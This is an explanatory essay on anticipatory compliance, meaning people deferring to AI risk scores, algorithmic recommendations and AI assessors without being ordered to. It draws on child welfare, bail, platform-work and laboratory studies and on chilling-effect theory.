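# Anticipatory compliance: when people follow an AI system before anyone tells them to

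## What anticipatory compliance is and how it can be measured

Anticipatory compliance means doing what one expects an authority to want before it has given an order or made a threat. The idea comes from the study of governments and the people who live under them. Historians of Nazi Germany, for instance, use the term "anticipatory obedience" for university administrators who got rid of Jewish colleagues without waiting for a decree. The idea now raises the question of whether workers and officials follow software recommendations because they assume somebody wants them to.

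A hypothetical caseworker in a county child welfare office is handling a neighbour's report that a nine-year-old is alone after school. She has talked to the neighbour and read the family's file, and she would close the report, but the software gives the case a risk score of 16 out of 20. She thinks the score is too high, probably because of the old convictions of the father, who moved out years ago. She opens an investigation anyway. No rule requires her to follow the score, and her supervisor has never mentioned it. She supposes that the managers who bought the software would prefer her to follow it, and that if anything happened to the child, she would have to explain why she ignored the score.

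Her signature is anticipatory compliance because it meets three conditions:

1. Nobody instructed her to follow the score.
2. She expected a preference or a penalty.
3. She acted differently from how she would have acted alone.

The caseworker would simply be obeying if a supervisor had told her to investigate every score above 15, and the score would have changed nothing if she had wanted to investigate from the start. Writers on AI most often skip the second condition, that she expects her managers to want this. She may instead change her decision because the score has convinced her, or because she relies on it in place of her own checking (automation bias). For her decision to count as anticipatory compliance, the expectation must be the reason she acted differently. The expectation can be wrong, since she may comply with what she thinks her managers want even if they don't care about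 the score. Two related concepts are chilling effects, where fear makes people give up things they are allowed to do, and over-compliance, where people do more than a rule asks.

The phrase "complying with an AI system" is a little odd here, since a risk score has no wishes to anticipate. The caseworker is guessing how managers, auditors, and perhaps a judge or a newspaper will react, and the score matters to her because they could later hold it against her. On some online platforms the software itself assigns the next job, so people there are guessing how the software works.

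### The rule of anticipated reactions

In the 1930s, the Harvard political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions, and he later gave it a chapter in *Man and His Government* (1963). He saw that most influence leaves no trace, because the people under it adjust before anything visible happens. He told of Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, who was asked how far public opinion affected foreign policy. Crowe could think of only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which it had forced the office to change course. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked the influence of public opinion on everyday decisions. Officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to possible moves, and because they guessed well, they rarely had to change course.

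Friedrich concluded from this that if an observer can trace even one reversal of a decision to a person or group, that person or group has probably influenced many other decisions that nobody had to reverse. In the child welfare office, an observer would look for the one time a manager reopened a high-scoring case that a caseworker had closed. Everybody heard about it, and it may account for a hundred signatures since.

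When there are no reversals, the rule can't be used to distinguish an office where everyone anticipates perfectly from one where the superiors aren't paying attention. Nor does it imply that people who anticipate a reaction are wrong about it. Before the First World War, the foreign secretary, Lord Grey, held back from declaring that Britain would fight beside France and Russia because he believed the cabinet would have to resign if he did. Friedrich thought Grey's prediction was correct but his hesitation was disastrous.

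### Advice, authority and legitimacy

It can be unclear whether anybody has told the caseworker to follow the score, because an organisation can pressure people without ordering them. It helps to distinguish advice, which a person may use or ignore, from authority, which is a right to have others follow, and legitimacy, which is their acceptance of that right.

Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, argue that an AI system's authority lies in the decision rights and the expectation of compliance that an organisation attaches to its output. On their account, authority is distinct from both trust and legitimacy. Employees may have to follow a system they distrust, or they may trust its advice but deny that it has any right to settle what they do. Their example is software that recommends how to divide up work. In one firm, staff can question the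 recommendation and a manager decides whether to adopt it. In another, the same recommendation becomes the default assignment, and anyone who departs from it must justify doing so. That rule gives the software more authority in the second firm, although it is no more capable there.

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has run something close to this arrangement. Its child welfare office scores incoming reports with a statistical tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) analysed a period when a report was labelled "mandatory screen-in" if the predicted risk of the child's removal from home reached 18, and a call worker needed a supervisor's approval to turn it away. A score of 17 did not require this approval. The county's more recent protocols, described in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services,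 2024), go further and fill in the decision beforehand: "screen in" for high-risk reports, and "screen out" where the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. Intake supervisors may change the entry, and the department says they "do so regularly".

A worker who opens an investigation under a label reading "mandatory" has been instructed to do so, even if an exception exists, so her conduct is poor evidence of anticipatory compliance. If she did the same at a score of 17, without that label, it might be good evidence. A rule that only requires workers to give reasons for departing from the score is an intermediate case. It doesn't order anyone to follow the score, so the first condition still holds, but it makes departing from it harder, and everyone can see which choice the organisation will query.

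A recommendation can change decisions even when the information behind it stays the same. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges in Kentucky, who could already see a prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation to set no money bail when the predicted risk was low or moderate. Judges had to consider the prediction but were free to make their own decision. Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50 per cent. Some of that rise could have come from judges who had ignored the predictions before the policy, so Albright estimated that judges had previously used them in about 80 per cent of cases and adjusted for this. For cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk, the recommendation alone still raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent.

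Albright's explanation is that judges risked less blame for a mistake, because if a released defendant committed a crime, part of the blame would now fall on whoever designed the recommendation. That would satisfy the second condition. But a judge might also have been persuaded that the recommendation drew the line in a sensible place, and the change in bail decisions would look much the same.

### Before the output and after it

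The caseworker complied after she saw the score but before anyone asked her about it. People can also comply earlier, by shaping their work to suit a system that has not yet produced any output about them.

In *Pacifying the Algorithm*, Bucher, Schou and Waldkirch (2020) called this behaviour "anticipatory compliance practices". They analysed 12,294 comments from an online community of freelancers who find work through digital platforms such as Upwork, where opaque software manages much of the relationship. The freelancers undervalued their own work, approached fewer clients, kept their emotions in check and tried to stay "under the radar" to satisfy mechanisms whose existence they partly assumed. They did this to stay on the platform. Bucher and colleagues argue that the workers helped give the algorithm these powers by behaving as though it had them. The evidence is what people chose to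 write in a forum, so only their own accounts support the third condition, that they would otherwise have acted differently.

Early compliance is much harder to measure than compliance after the output, when there is at least a recommendation to compare with the decision. A freelancer who never sends the proposal leaves nothing to compare. Something similar could happen in the child welfare office if the caseworker began writing up her calls to match the score she expected. Her notes would then agree with the score, and anyone reading the office's records could wrongly conclude that the two judgments were independent.

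### The weight of advice

The standard laboratory measure of compliance after the output is the weight of advice. It is calculated from three numbers: the person's first estimate, the advice, and the person's final estimate.

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the caseworker first puts the risk to the child at 20 on a scale of 100. The software's estimate is 60, and she revises hers to 44. She has moved 24 of the 40 points between her first estimate and the software's, so the weight is 24 ÷ 40 = 0.6. A weight of 0 would mean she had ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she had adopted it fully. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice and exceeds 1 if she moves past it. If her first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and her case drops out of the data.

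*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in earlier research moved about 0.3 of the way towards advice on average, while general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI system moved about 0.54. A rational person would move roughly half way towards well-meant advice that is independent of their first estimate. So 0.6 is somewhat high but not strange, and it might be too low for a very accurate system.

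In their own experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches without help, waited two weeks, and judged the same patches again with an AI system's estimate in view. The experts still set the final number themselves. The first estimate is the closest an experiment gets to the third condition, since it records what the person does alone. It is only an approximation, because someone who judges the same patch twice may give two different numbers with no AI involved, and the formula counts that difference as a response to the advice.

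The formula does not show why people follow advice. Rosbach and colleagues credit the measure to Harvey and Fischer (1997), whose *Taking Advice* studies that question. Harvey and Fischer trained people to different levels on a judgment task, then offered them advice they were free to ignore. Even experienced people took a little advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help outright. Everybody took more advice from people with more experience than themselves, seemingly to get the answer right. Experienced people also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, as if to share the responsibility. Only this last motive is close to anticipatory compliance, but all three affect the measured weight in the same direction.

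One way to separate the motives would be to ask the caseworker for another estimate, with a promise that nobody in the office will see it. Suppose she privately puts the risk at 28 after reading the score, then signs for 44. Reading the score changed her belief by 8 points, a weight of 0.2. The other 16 points, a weight of 0.4, are the difference between what she believes and what she is willing to sign. If she trusts the promise, anticipatory compliance would show up in that difference.

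Experiments seldom create the conditions for such a gap. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used novices. A volunteer without a supervisor or a career in the field has little reason to expect a penalty. Raees and Papangelis also warn that agreement with an AI system does not show how the advice influenced people, who may have to rely on a system they do not trust.

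### Override rates

Outside the laboratory there is usually no first estimate, so organisations count overrides instead, meaning decisions that depart from what the system recommended. A low override rate may mean that staff are rubber-stamping the recommendations, or it may equally mean that the system is good and staff agree with it.

Suppose two offices each handle 100 reports and override the score in 5. In the first, caseworkers disagreed with the score 5 times and overrode it every time. In the second, they disagreed 30 times and gave way 25 times. Both offices report an override rate of 5 per cent, but the share of disagreements that end in an override is 100 per cent in the first and about 17 per cent in the second. An office can calculate that share only if someone records the disagreements. Even then, the share doesn't show why caseworkers gave way in the 25 cases. Some were afraid,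 others will have doubted themselves on reflection, and a few were probably tired.

A high correction rate is also hard to interpret, because staff may be overriding good recommendations out of habit or prejudice. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes this point and recommends interpreting these rates alongside the reasons staff give, the time they spend and a qualitative review of individual cases.

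Researchers can learn more about people's motives by varying what they have to fear while keeping the advice the same. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) did this with elections in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*. Judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. If the algorithm had merely persuaded them, the election should have made no difference. Voters had given no instruction, so this looks like anticipation, but the judges may have been anticipating that voters would favor detention whether or not an algorithm recommended it.

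The other method is to study what people say when they discuss a decision. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found, among other things, that they disregarded scores in the middle of the range, which an override rate could not have shown. Transcripts can still miss people's motives, because a caseworker who signed out of fear of her supervisor is unlikely to say so with the supervisor in the room.

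## The view that people comply because they expect a penalty

The caseworker may open an investigation she thinks is unnecessary because she expects her managers to punish her for ignoring the score if she closes the report and the child is harmed. On this view, following an AI system against one's own judgment is a chilling effect. Her office lets her override the score, but she is afraid to do it, much as people may hold back lawful speech because they fear the consequences.

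This view can explain why a caseworker would follow software without being ordered to and without believing that it is right. It also explains why people might defer more when they have more to lose, as elected judges seemed to do with an algorithm's advice shortly before a vote. But researchers have found it much easier to show that people change their behaviour than to show that they do so out of fear of a penalty.

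### Fear of legal error, or conformity

Lawyers developed the theory to protect free speech. *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978) starts from the fact that courts make mistakes. Suppose an editor has a true story about a politician. Libel law punishes only false stories, so she may lawfully print it. But she can't be sure that a jury will believe her sources, and even a case she wins will cost money, so she drops the story, and a law meant to deter false stories has deterred a true one as well.

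On Schauer's account, the chill arises because people can't rely on a court to recognise that lawful speech is lawful. It gets worse as courts make more mistakes and as penalties get heavier. Schauer also thought that wrongly punishing speech was usually a worse mistake than wrongly tolerating it, so lawmakers should write rules that favour the speaker. The caseworker is in a similar position to the editor. Her office may allow any override made in good faith, but she doubts that an inquiry into a child's death would recognise that she had acted in good faith.

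Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, offers a rival account based on social conformity. He argues that theories of deterrence miss much of what happens when people feel watched or unsure of the rules, because in those situations people conform to what they take the norm to be. Conformity can change what people say as well as silence them. Deterrence can also do both, since people who fear punishment often express themselves differently rather than less, as Norton (2025) points out in *Fear and Free Speech*. On Penney's account, the caseworker might follow the score because that seems to be what people in her office do, even if she were certain that nobody would ever punish her.

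One could try to separate the two accounts by promising the caseworker immunity for honest mistakes. This should make her more willing to override the score if she fears a penalty, but have little effect if she is conforming. Telling her that half her colleagues overrode a similar score last month would separate the accounts less well, because it would both change her idea of the norm and reassure her that people who override keep their jobs.

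People can also act ahead of an order without fearing a penalty. Rollason and Hirsch, in *Compliance*, describe how traffic in London had fallen by 40 per cent by 18 March 2020, five days before the government imposed the first national lockdown. Driving was still legal, and nobody was fining drivers. Some people were probably copying their neighbours, and many were sensibly afraid of the virus.

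### Wikipedia after the surveillance disclosures

The best-known attempt to measure a chill concerns government surveillance. In June 2013, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor, about the US National Security Agency's mass monitoring of the internet. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, asked whether people then read less about sensitive subjects. He used a US Department of Homeland Security keyword list to choose 48 Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism, and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. Reading the articles was legal throughout, and nobody had told readers to stop.

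Average monthly views fell from 2,775,709 before the disclosures to 2,249,095 afterwards, a drop of about 19 per cent. Penney then fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after June 2013 to estimate the sudden change separately from the gradual one. He found an immediate loss of 995,085 views, about a third of the total for May.

The article on Hamas distorted these figures. Its views jumped to roughly 0.9 million and 1.2 million during the wars in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014, against about 72,000 in an ordinary month. Without it, the immediate loss was 693,617 views, or just under 25 per cent, and the trend changed from a rise of 41,421 views each month to a fall of 26,092. With it included, the trend showed no statistically significant change. Removing an article whose readership followed a war was reasonable, but the evidence for a lasting chill depends on that removal.

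Another difficulty is that traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15 per cent in the same month. Penney therefore compared the 30 terrorism articles that raised the most privacy concerns with articles on domestic security agencies, which he expected to worry readers less. The terrorism articles immediately lost about 26 per cent of their views and the security articles about 19 per cent, although the fall for the security articles was not statistically significant. Subtracting the general fall of 15 points leaves 11 points for terrorism and 4 for security. Views of a further set of articles, on infrastructure such as bridges and power lines, hardly changed.

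These comparisons make a chill plausible, but they aren't an experiment. Penney acknowledges that he could not have a true control group, since the surveillance potentially affected everyone online. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 may also have drawn extra readers to articles on terrorism just before the disclosures, in which case some of the later fall was a return to normal. Penney also surveyed internet users about how likely they were to avoid the 48 topics under government monitoring. Their average rating was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, which he considers noteworthy, though it is below the midpoint.

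Legal scholars had doubted the idea for decades before this study, and Penney quotes several of them. Schauer himself admitted that the theory's assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable". Vincent Blasi wrote of "crude behavioral speculation". Daniel Solove objected that nobody can observe what people would have said without the surveillance, and that if courts took people's word for it, anyone could claim to have been chilled. The Wikipedia study partly answers Solove, because page views record what people did rather than what they say about themselves, but they don't record motives. A missing view could come from somebody who was afraid of the government or from somebody who felt that respectable people don't look up car bombs. Penney's later theory of conformity fits his earlier data about as well as fear does.

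### When an uncertain rule makes people do too much

Schauer's editor is too cautious because she doesn't know how a court will rule, but uncertainty can also make people not cautious enough. Calfee and Craswell (1985; journal version 1986) worked out when each happens in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*. Their model is useful here because office rules on overriding software tend to be vague.

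They use the example of a railway whose sparks can set fire to farmers' fields. The railway can reduce the risk by running fewer trains or by buying better spark arresters. Let x be the level of risk it allows, B(x) what it gains from running at that level, and L(x) the damage that farmers can expect. The best level for society, x\*, is the point where a little more risk would gain the railway exactly as much as it would cost the farmers:

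B′(x\*) = L′(x\*)

If everybody knew that the legal limit was x\*, the railway would choose x\* and owe nothing. But the law only demands "reasonable care", and the railway must choose before it knows where a court will draw the line. Let p(x) be the probability that the court finds risk x excessive, in which case the railway pays for all the damage. Its expected payoff is then

B(x) − p(x)L(x)

Starting from x\*, a small increase in risk changes this payoff at the rate

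[1 − p(x\*)]L′(x\*) − p′(x\*)L(x\*)

If the result is positive, the railway does better by taking more risk than is best for society (under-compliance), and if it is negative, by taking less (over-compliance). The amount before the minus sign is the railway's incentive to be careless, since it may never have to pay for the extra damage. The amount after it is the incentive to be careful, since more risk makes it more likely that the court will hold the railway liable for all the damage, including what a reasonable railway would also have caused.

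For example, suppose a fire costs $1 million, the best level of risk is 10 per cent a year, and the court's line is equally likely to fall anywhere between 5 and 15 per cent. At a risk of 10 per cent, the expected damage is $100,000 and the chance of liability is one half, so the railway expects to pay $50,000. If it cuts the risk to 9 per cent, the expected damage falls to $90,000 and the chance of liability to 40 per cent, so it expects to pay $36,000, which is $14,000 less. Near the best level, cutting the risk by one point costs about as much as the damage it prevents, or $10,000. The railway will therefore make the cut and be more careful than society needs it to be.

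Now suppose the chance of liability is one half whatever the railway does, perhaps because it depends on whether the farmers can find a lawyer. Cutting the risk to 9 per cent saves only $5,000, which doesn't justify spending $10,000, so the railway will let the risk rise instead. Uncertainty therefore produces over-compliance only if being more careful lowers the chance of punishment enough.

Calfee and Craswell found two other routes to under-compliance. The best level of risk may be so close to zero that the railway faces little expected damage. Or the court may charge the railway only for the damage above what the law would have allowed, so a slight breach costs almost nothing. Under that rule, uncertainty can never produce over-compliance. Risk aversion, by contrast, strengthens the incentive to over-comply. This probably matters more for a caseworker than for a railway, because her whole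 career is at stake.

Uncertainty can harm even people whose conduct it barely changes. Baker and Raskolnikov use this in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* to explain why large companies will accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. Some caseworkers might likewise prefer a clear order to follow the score over permission to override it within limits they have to guess.

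Copyright law gives cautious websites good reason to remove some lawful material along with the unlawful. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a site that hosts its users' uploads can avoid paying damages for their infringements if it promptly removes material after a valid notice from the copyright owner. If the site leaves the material up because it thinks the use is lawful, it risks losing that protection and having to defend itself in court. Removing a lawful video usually leaves it with nothing worse than an unhappy user, and the Act largely shields it from that user's claims. This resembles anticipatory compliance because the copyright owner has no power to order the removal and the site does more than the law requires. It is not quite the same, since the owner has asked for the removal.

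### The arithmetic of an override

The same logic applies to the caseworker, and another invented example shows how far fear could take her. Let q be the probability, in her own judgment, that the score is wrong. She expects an amount of blame F if she follows a wrong score, and an amount V if her override turns out to be wrong. On average, following the score costs her qF and overriding it costs her (1 − q)V. If she cares only about blame, overriding pays when qF is larger than (1 − q)V, or in other words when

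q > V ÷ (V + F)

If V and F are equal, the threshold is 0.5, so she overrides whenever she thinks the score is more likely to be wrong than right. This is presumably what a sensible manager would want. If V is 9 and F is 1, the threshold is 0.9, and she will follow a score that she is 80 per cent sure is wrong. She has checked the score herself and believes her own result but won't sign it, so this is not automation bias.

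The ratio of 9 to 1 can arise even when managers are fair. They might assign the same 9 units of blame to each mistake but find out about every bad override and only one in nine needless investigations.

Many offices also make people justify an override, which takes time whether or not the override is right. If this costs her a fixed amount c, overriding pays when

q > (V + c) ÷ (V + F)

With V and F both at 5 and c at 1, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6. With V at 9, F at 1 and c at 0.5, it rises from 0.9 to 0.95. If c is 1 in that second office, the threshold reaches 1, and she gains nothing by overriding even when she is certain the score is wrong. The same is true whenever the paperwork burdens her at least as much as the blame for following a wrong score. A manager who asks for written reasons to encourage careful thought could easily end up with no overrides at all.

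A real caseworker also cares about getting the case right. Suppose she feels 10 units of regret for either mistake, on top of the blame. With V at 9 and F at 1, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 19 ÷ 30, or about 0.63. Her regret reduces the effect of lopsided blame but doesn't remove it. How lopsided the blame is in professional work depends heavily on liability rules and performance targets.

The threshold also depends on whether the score is high or low. A caseworker who overrides a high score closes the report, and a mistake could end in a child's death and a newspaper story. Wrongly overriding a low score opens an investigation that wastes a few days of staff time. For a low score, V might be 1 and F might be 9, which would put the threshold at 0.1. A frightened caseworker would then follow nearly every high score and overrule low ones on a slight suspicion, whereas someone who trusted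 the software would follow both. But a caseworker who feared only for the child would behave much like one who feared for her job. To tell these two apart, a researcher would have to vary how much blame the caseworker would face while keeping the danger to the child the same.

### Freelancers and crowdworkers

Platform workers seem a natural example of people who comply out of fear, because a platform can cut off their income without much explanation. Bucher and colleagues analysed forum comments by freelancers who undersold themselves and lay low without being told to. The freelancers did this to stay on the platform, which the researchers call a "shadow employer", and it meant extra work for them.

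Losing access to the platform is a serious penalty, so fear is a reasonable explanation for staying "under the radar". But a freelancer who charges less than her work is worth may just be competing for good ratings. Forum members also read each other's advice, so some may have adopted a habit because everyone there seemed to have it. The comments reflect all three motives, and we can't work out the proportions by counting comments.

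Fear is easier to see when workers have a grievance but keep quiet about it. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on food couriers and other platform workers. Some of these workers are frustrated with the software but do nothing about it, often because they depend on the income and fear sanctions. Others take the bolder strategy of hiding their location with fake GPS devices or swapping accounts with one another. Dasgupta and colleagues also interviewed 17 managers who had worked for ten delivery platforms, and found that the platforms close the loopholes workers exploit, so couriers who outwit the software may help to make it stricter.

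For *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman spent more than three years studying freelancers on a platform that hid the criteria its algorithm used to evaluate them. The freelancers felt controlled by the algorithm but could not align their actions with its criteria. Their position was close to that of Calfee and Craswell's railway, whose chance of being held liable stays the same whatever it does. People in that position can strongly fear a penalty and still have little idea how to avoid it.

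van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, followed 435 European crowdworkers, who do online jobs through digital platforms, over three waves of data. Workers who perceived more algorithmic surveillance had less trust, a weaker sense of fairness and more concern about their privacy. These attitudes were in turn related to whether they intended to comply with the surveillance, alter it or resist it. The damage to trust and fairness was greater among workers who felt that the system took their work out of context, although the effect on their privacy concerns was smaller.

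This study is more about legitimacy than fear. Worrying about privacy is a kind of fear, but it differs from expecting a penalty for disobedience, and a worker may comply because she thinks the system is fair. The researchers also measured intentions, and a crowdworker who intends to resist may still comply when she needs money for rent.

### Presenting oneself to an AI assessor

Experiments can separate the motives better than surveys. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about applying for a job or a college place. People described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they thought AI would assess them, though nobody had told them that the AI preferred analytical people.

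In a pilot study on Upwork, the researchers posted two job advertisements for an event planner that differed only in whether they named an AI system or a human as the assessor. The 278 applicants rated themselves on a scale from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). Applicants averaged 4.41 when the assessor was an AI and 4.02 when it was a human. The researchers could not guarantee random assignment on the platform, so this result is suggestive at best.

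A later study came close to measuring how people behave when they aren't being assessed. Participants who were told nothing about an assessment before describing how they approached tasks scored an average of 5.42 out of 7 for analytical thinking. The average was 5.60 among those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 among those who expected AI. So participants adjusted to human assessors too, but the increase was more than twice as large for AI. If an employer had set a cut-off of 6, then 27 per cent of the participants would have got the job only with AI as the assessor.

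Goergen and colleagues then tested why this happens. People competed for a place in a paid research pool by ranking eight of their own attributes, four analytical and four intuitive. Before the ranking, some of the people who expected an algorithm to assess them had to write down why they might be wrong about what it was good at. This removed the effect, and they ranked themselves much like people who expected a human. In another version, participants wrote down why the algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. They then presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people with a human assessor.

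These results suggest that people adjusted strategically. Every group was competing for the same prize and faced the same risk of rejection, and only their beliefs about the assessor differed. Fear of rejection may explain why people adjusted at all, but it can't explain why the direction reversed after a few minutes of writing. A more direct test of fear was inconclusive. In a study of 1,166 people, the effect seemed stronger among those who worry about negative evaluation, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and this worry was one of many traits the researchers checked. Conformity is also a weak explanation because the participants had no colleagues to copy, although they did share the common belief that computers are logical.

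The effect shrank but did not disappear when participants learned that AI would handle the first stages and a human would make the final decision. Some people apparently still adjust to the AI even when they know a human will decide.

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 images, with a bonus of $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30 per cent. About half the workers were told that ChatGPT would judge the captions, and the rest that a person would. Those with the AI judge wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, compared with 229) but spent less time on each (85 seconds, compared with 94). For a given length, their captions were worse by between 12 and 21 per cent of a standard deviation, depending on how the researchers graded them. If people feared AI assessors, one might instead expect them to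 work more carefully when an AI was judging.

The workers were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, which the researchers inferred mainly from pasted text. Tool use did not explain the lower quality, because captions written with help tended to be better. The workers may have guessed that a machine would reward length, or they may have felt less embarrassed about giving it careless work. Either way, they changed their behavior without instructions. Fear of the machine is an unlikely reason, because it could at most withhold a dollar, whereas a caseworker's score is kept in a file that her managers can read.

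## The view that people obey AI as an authority

A group of tourists once cycled into a motorway tunnel in Amsterdam because their navigation app showed a cycle lane there. One of them told a television reporter that he had seen the red signs and thought he wasn't allowed in. He rode on even though no manager was watching him and the app could not have punished him for turning round.

The story appears in *Computer says no* (Weggemans, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Leiden University that argues people can treat a machine as an authority. Weggemans follows the philosopher Hannah Arendt in distinguishing authority from force and argument. Someone with authority doesn't need to threaten or convince people, because they already accept that they should listen. On this view, the caseworker opens an investigation because the score is 16 and she thinks of a score as something to follow, and she would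 do so even if her managers promised never to look at the file.

This view could explain why people follow a machine they believe is wrong when nobody can punish them for ignoring it. But authority usually has persuasion and force behind it, as Weggemans accepts. People assume that the computer's output could be justified if anyone asked, which leaves them "persuaded in advance". They may also know that somebody could make them comply. Weggemans stops calling it authority once anyone has to use force, but a caseworker who follows the score because her managers could discipline her would fit both his definition and an explanation based on fear of a penalty. To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to remove the penalty and any reason to think that the AI knows better, then see whether people still obey.

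### A costly rule that nobody enforced

Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI versus humans as authority figures*, came close to this with 977 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person saw 20 coins on a screen, and one vanished every second. Pressing a stop button saved the remaining coins, worth 10 cents each, so anyone who pressed it at once could keep $2.

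The screen also showed a minus sign, and the rule in the instructions was to press the button after the sign changed to a plus. The sign changed after 12 seconds, when 12 coins worth $1.20 had gone. Participants didn't know how long they would have to wait, but they had to answer questions correctly to show they understood the payments. There was no penalty for breaking the rule, but people who broke it didn't finish sooner, because everyone had to wait until the 20 seconds were up.

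In the instructions, 487 people read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and 490 read that another US Prolific user had. Both statements had some basis in fact. The researchers had asked ChatGPT in 100 separate chats whether it would impose the rule, and it chose to in 45. Of 291 Prolific users who answered the same question, 28 per cent chose to impose it.

When ChatGPT had set the rule, 64.3 per cent of people followed it, compared with 63.9 per cent when a person had set it. Suri and colleagues had predicted that more people would obey the human. They also tested whether the rates were close enough to treat as equal, and could rule out a difference of more than 6.7 percentage points in either direction. They took that margin from their earlier work on how far people change their behaviour to please an experimenter.

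The design is useful because it excludes most of the usual reasons for obeying. Suri and colleagues consider four reasons: respect for rules themselves, rewards and penalties, the expectations of others, and concern for the people a decision affects. In the coins task, participants earned more by breaking the rule and hurt nobody by doing so, which leaves respect for rules and the expectations of others. They also had little reason to think that ChatGPT had special knowledge about when to press a button. The caseworker's reasons are harder to separate, because she has a child and a career to think about and the score may well be right.

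Admittedly, following the rule cost people only about 30 cents on average, if each of the study's four parts was equally likely to be chosen for payment. The researchers paid each person a bonus for just one part, chosen at random.

People were more likely to obey if they thought one should generally follow rules in such situations, or if they expected many others to obey. They were less likely to obey if they considered it acceptable to break the rule. None of these beliefs differed much between the two groups. On average, people expected 68 per cent of others to follow ChatGPT's rule and 67 per cent to follow the human's.

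Participants also said what they would do if they knew how many others disapproved of breaking the rule. If no more than a fifth disapproved, 44 per cent would follow ChatGPT's rule, compared with 74 per cent if more than four fifths disapproved. For the human's rule, the figures were 44 and 80 per cent, and the differences between the two rule setters were not statistically significant. About a third of participants would obey whatever the others thought, and about a sixth would never obey. These results look more like Penney's social conformity than special respect for machines.

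The researchers expected people to obey more when they felt close to whoever set the rule. Participants rated this closeness from 1 to 11 by making two circles overlap. The average was 5.7 for a fellow Prolific user and 3.9 for ChatGPT, so if closeness mattered a great deal, people should have obeyed ChatGPT less than the fellow user. In the coins task, 67 per cent of those who felt closer to ChatGPT obeyed it, compared with 62 per cent of those who felt more distant, a difference that chance could explain.

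Closeness did predict what people said they would do once they knew how others felt or behaved. Each extra point on the scale went with about two percentage points more compliance, for both rule setters. But people rated their closeness after the coins task, so obeying may have made some of them feel closer. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) also describes contrary evidence from research in which users liked personable AI better but were more likely to obey AI that sounded robotic.

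It would be a mistake to conclude from the coins task that ChatGPT has authority over people.

People obeyed ChatGPT's rule as much as they obeyed a rule from a stranger with no authority. They must therefore have been responding mostly to the rule itself, or to the researchers who put it in the instructions. People had noticed who set the rule, since those given ChatGPT's rule were much less likely to say that it felt as though it came from a real person. Both groups trusted the rule setter about equally, and people's attitudes to AI did not predict whether they obeyed ChatGPT.

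The experiment is evidence against the idea that people ignore a rule because a machine made it. Office workers might follow minor rules almost as readily if software wrote them, at least when little depends on those rules. But the participants had an explicit rule to follow, so their compliance was not anticipatory.

### Robots that urge people to continue

Unlike the anonymous stranger in the coins task, the human in an older experiment wore a lab coat. Cormier, Newman and colleagues studied whether a robot could pressure people into continuing a tedious task in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013). Two of the researchers described the set-up in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). Participants spent up to 80 minutes at a computer changing file extensions from .jpg to .png. The researchers told them twice aloud and once in writing that they could leave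 at any time.

When somebody tried to quit, the experimenter answered with up to four prods, beginning with a polite request and ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." Anyone who still insisted on quitting could leave. The researchers modelled the procedure on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter pressed people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks.

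Half the participants had a human experimenter, a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat, and 86 per cent of them stayed to the end. The other half had a robot 58 centimetres tall with a child-like voice, and 46 per cent of them stayed to the end. People argued with the robot and offered it compromises. Some said afterwards they had thought it might be broken but kept renaming files anyway.

The human had far more authority than the robot in this experiment, while the human and the AI had about equal authority in the coins task. This is most likely because the actor, unlike the Prolific user, had a role that people recognise. The experiments also differ in other ways. For example, it is harder to walk out on a man in the same room than to ignore a line of text.

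It is also unclear whether the robot itself had authority over the 46 per cent. Participants believed it was an advanced AI, but a person in the next room was secretly controlling it. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes the researchers' warning that people may treat a human, rather than the robot, as the one in charge. The participants may therefore have been obeying the scientists who put the robot on the desk. The experiment had only two conditions, so it can't show how many would have stayed if they had seen only a written reminder on the screen.

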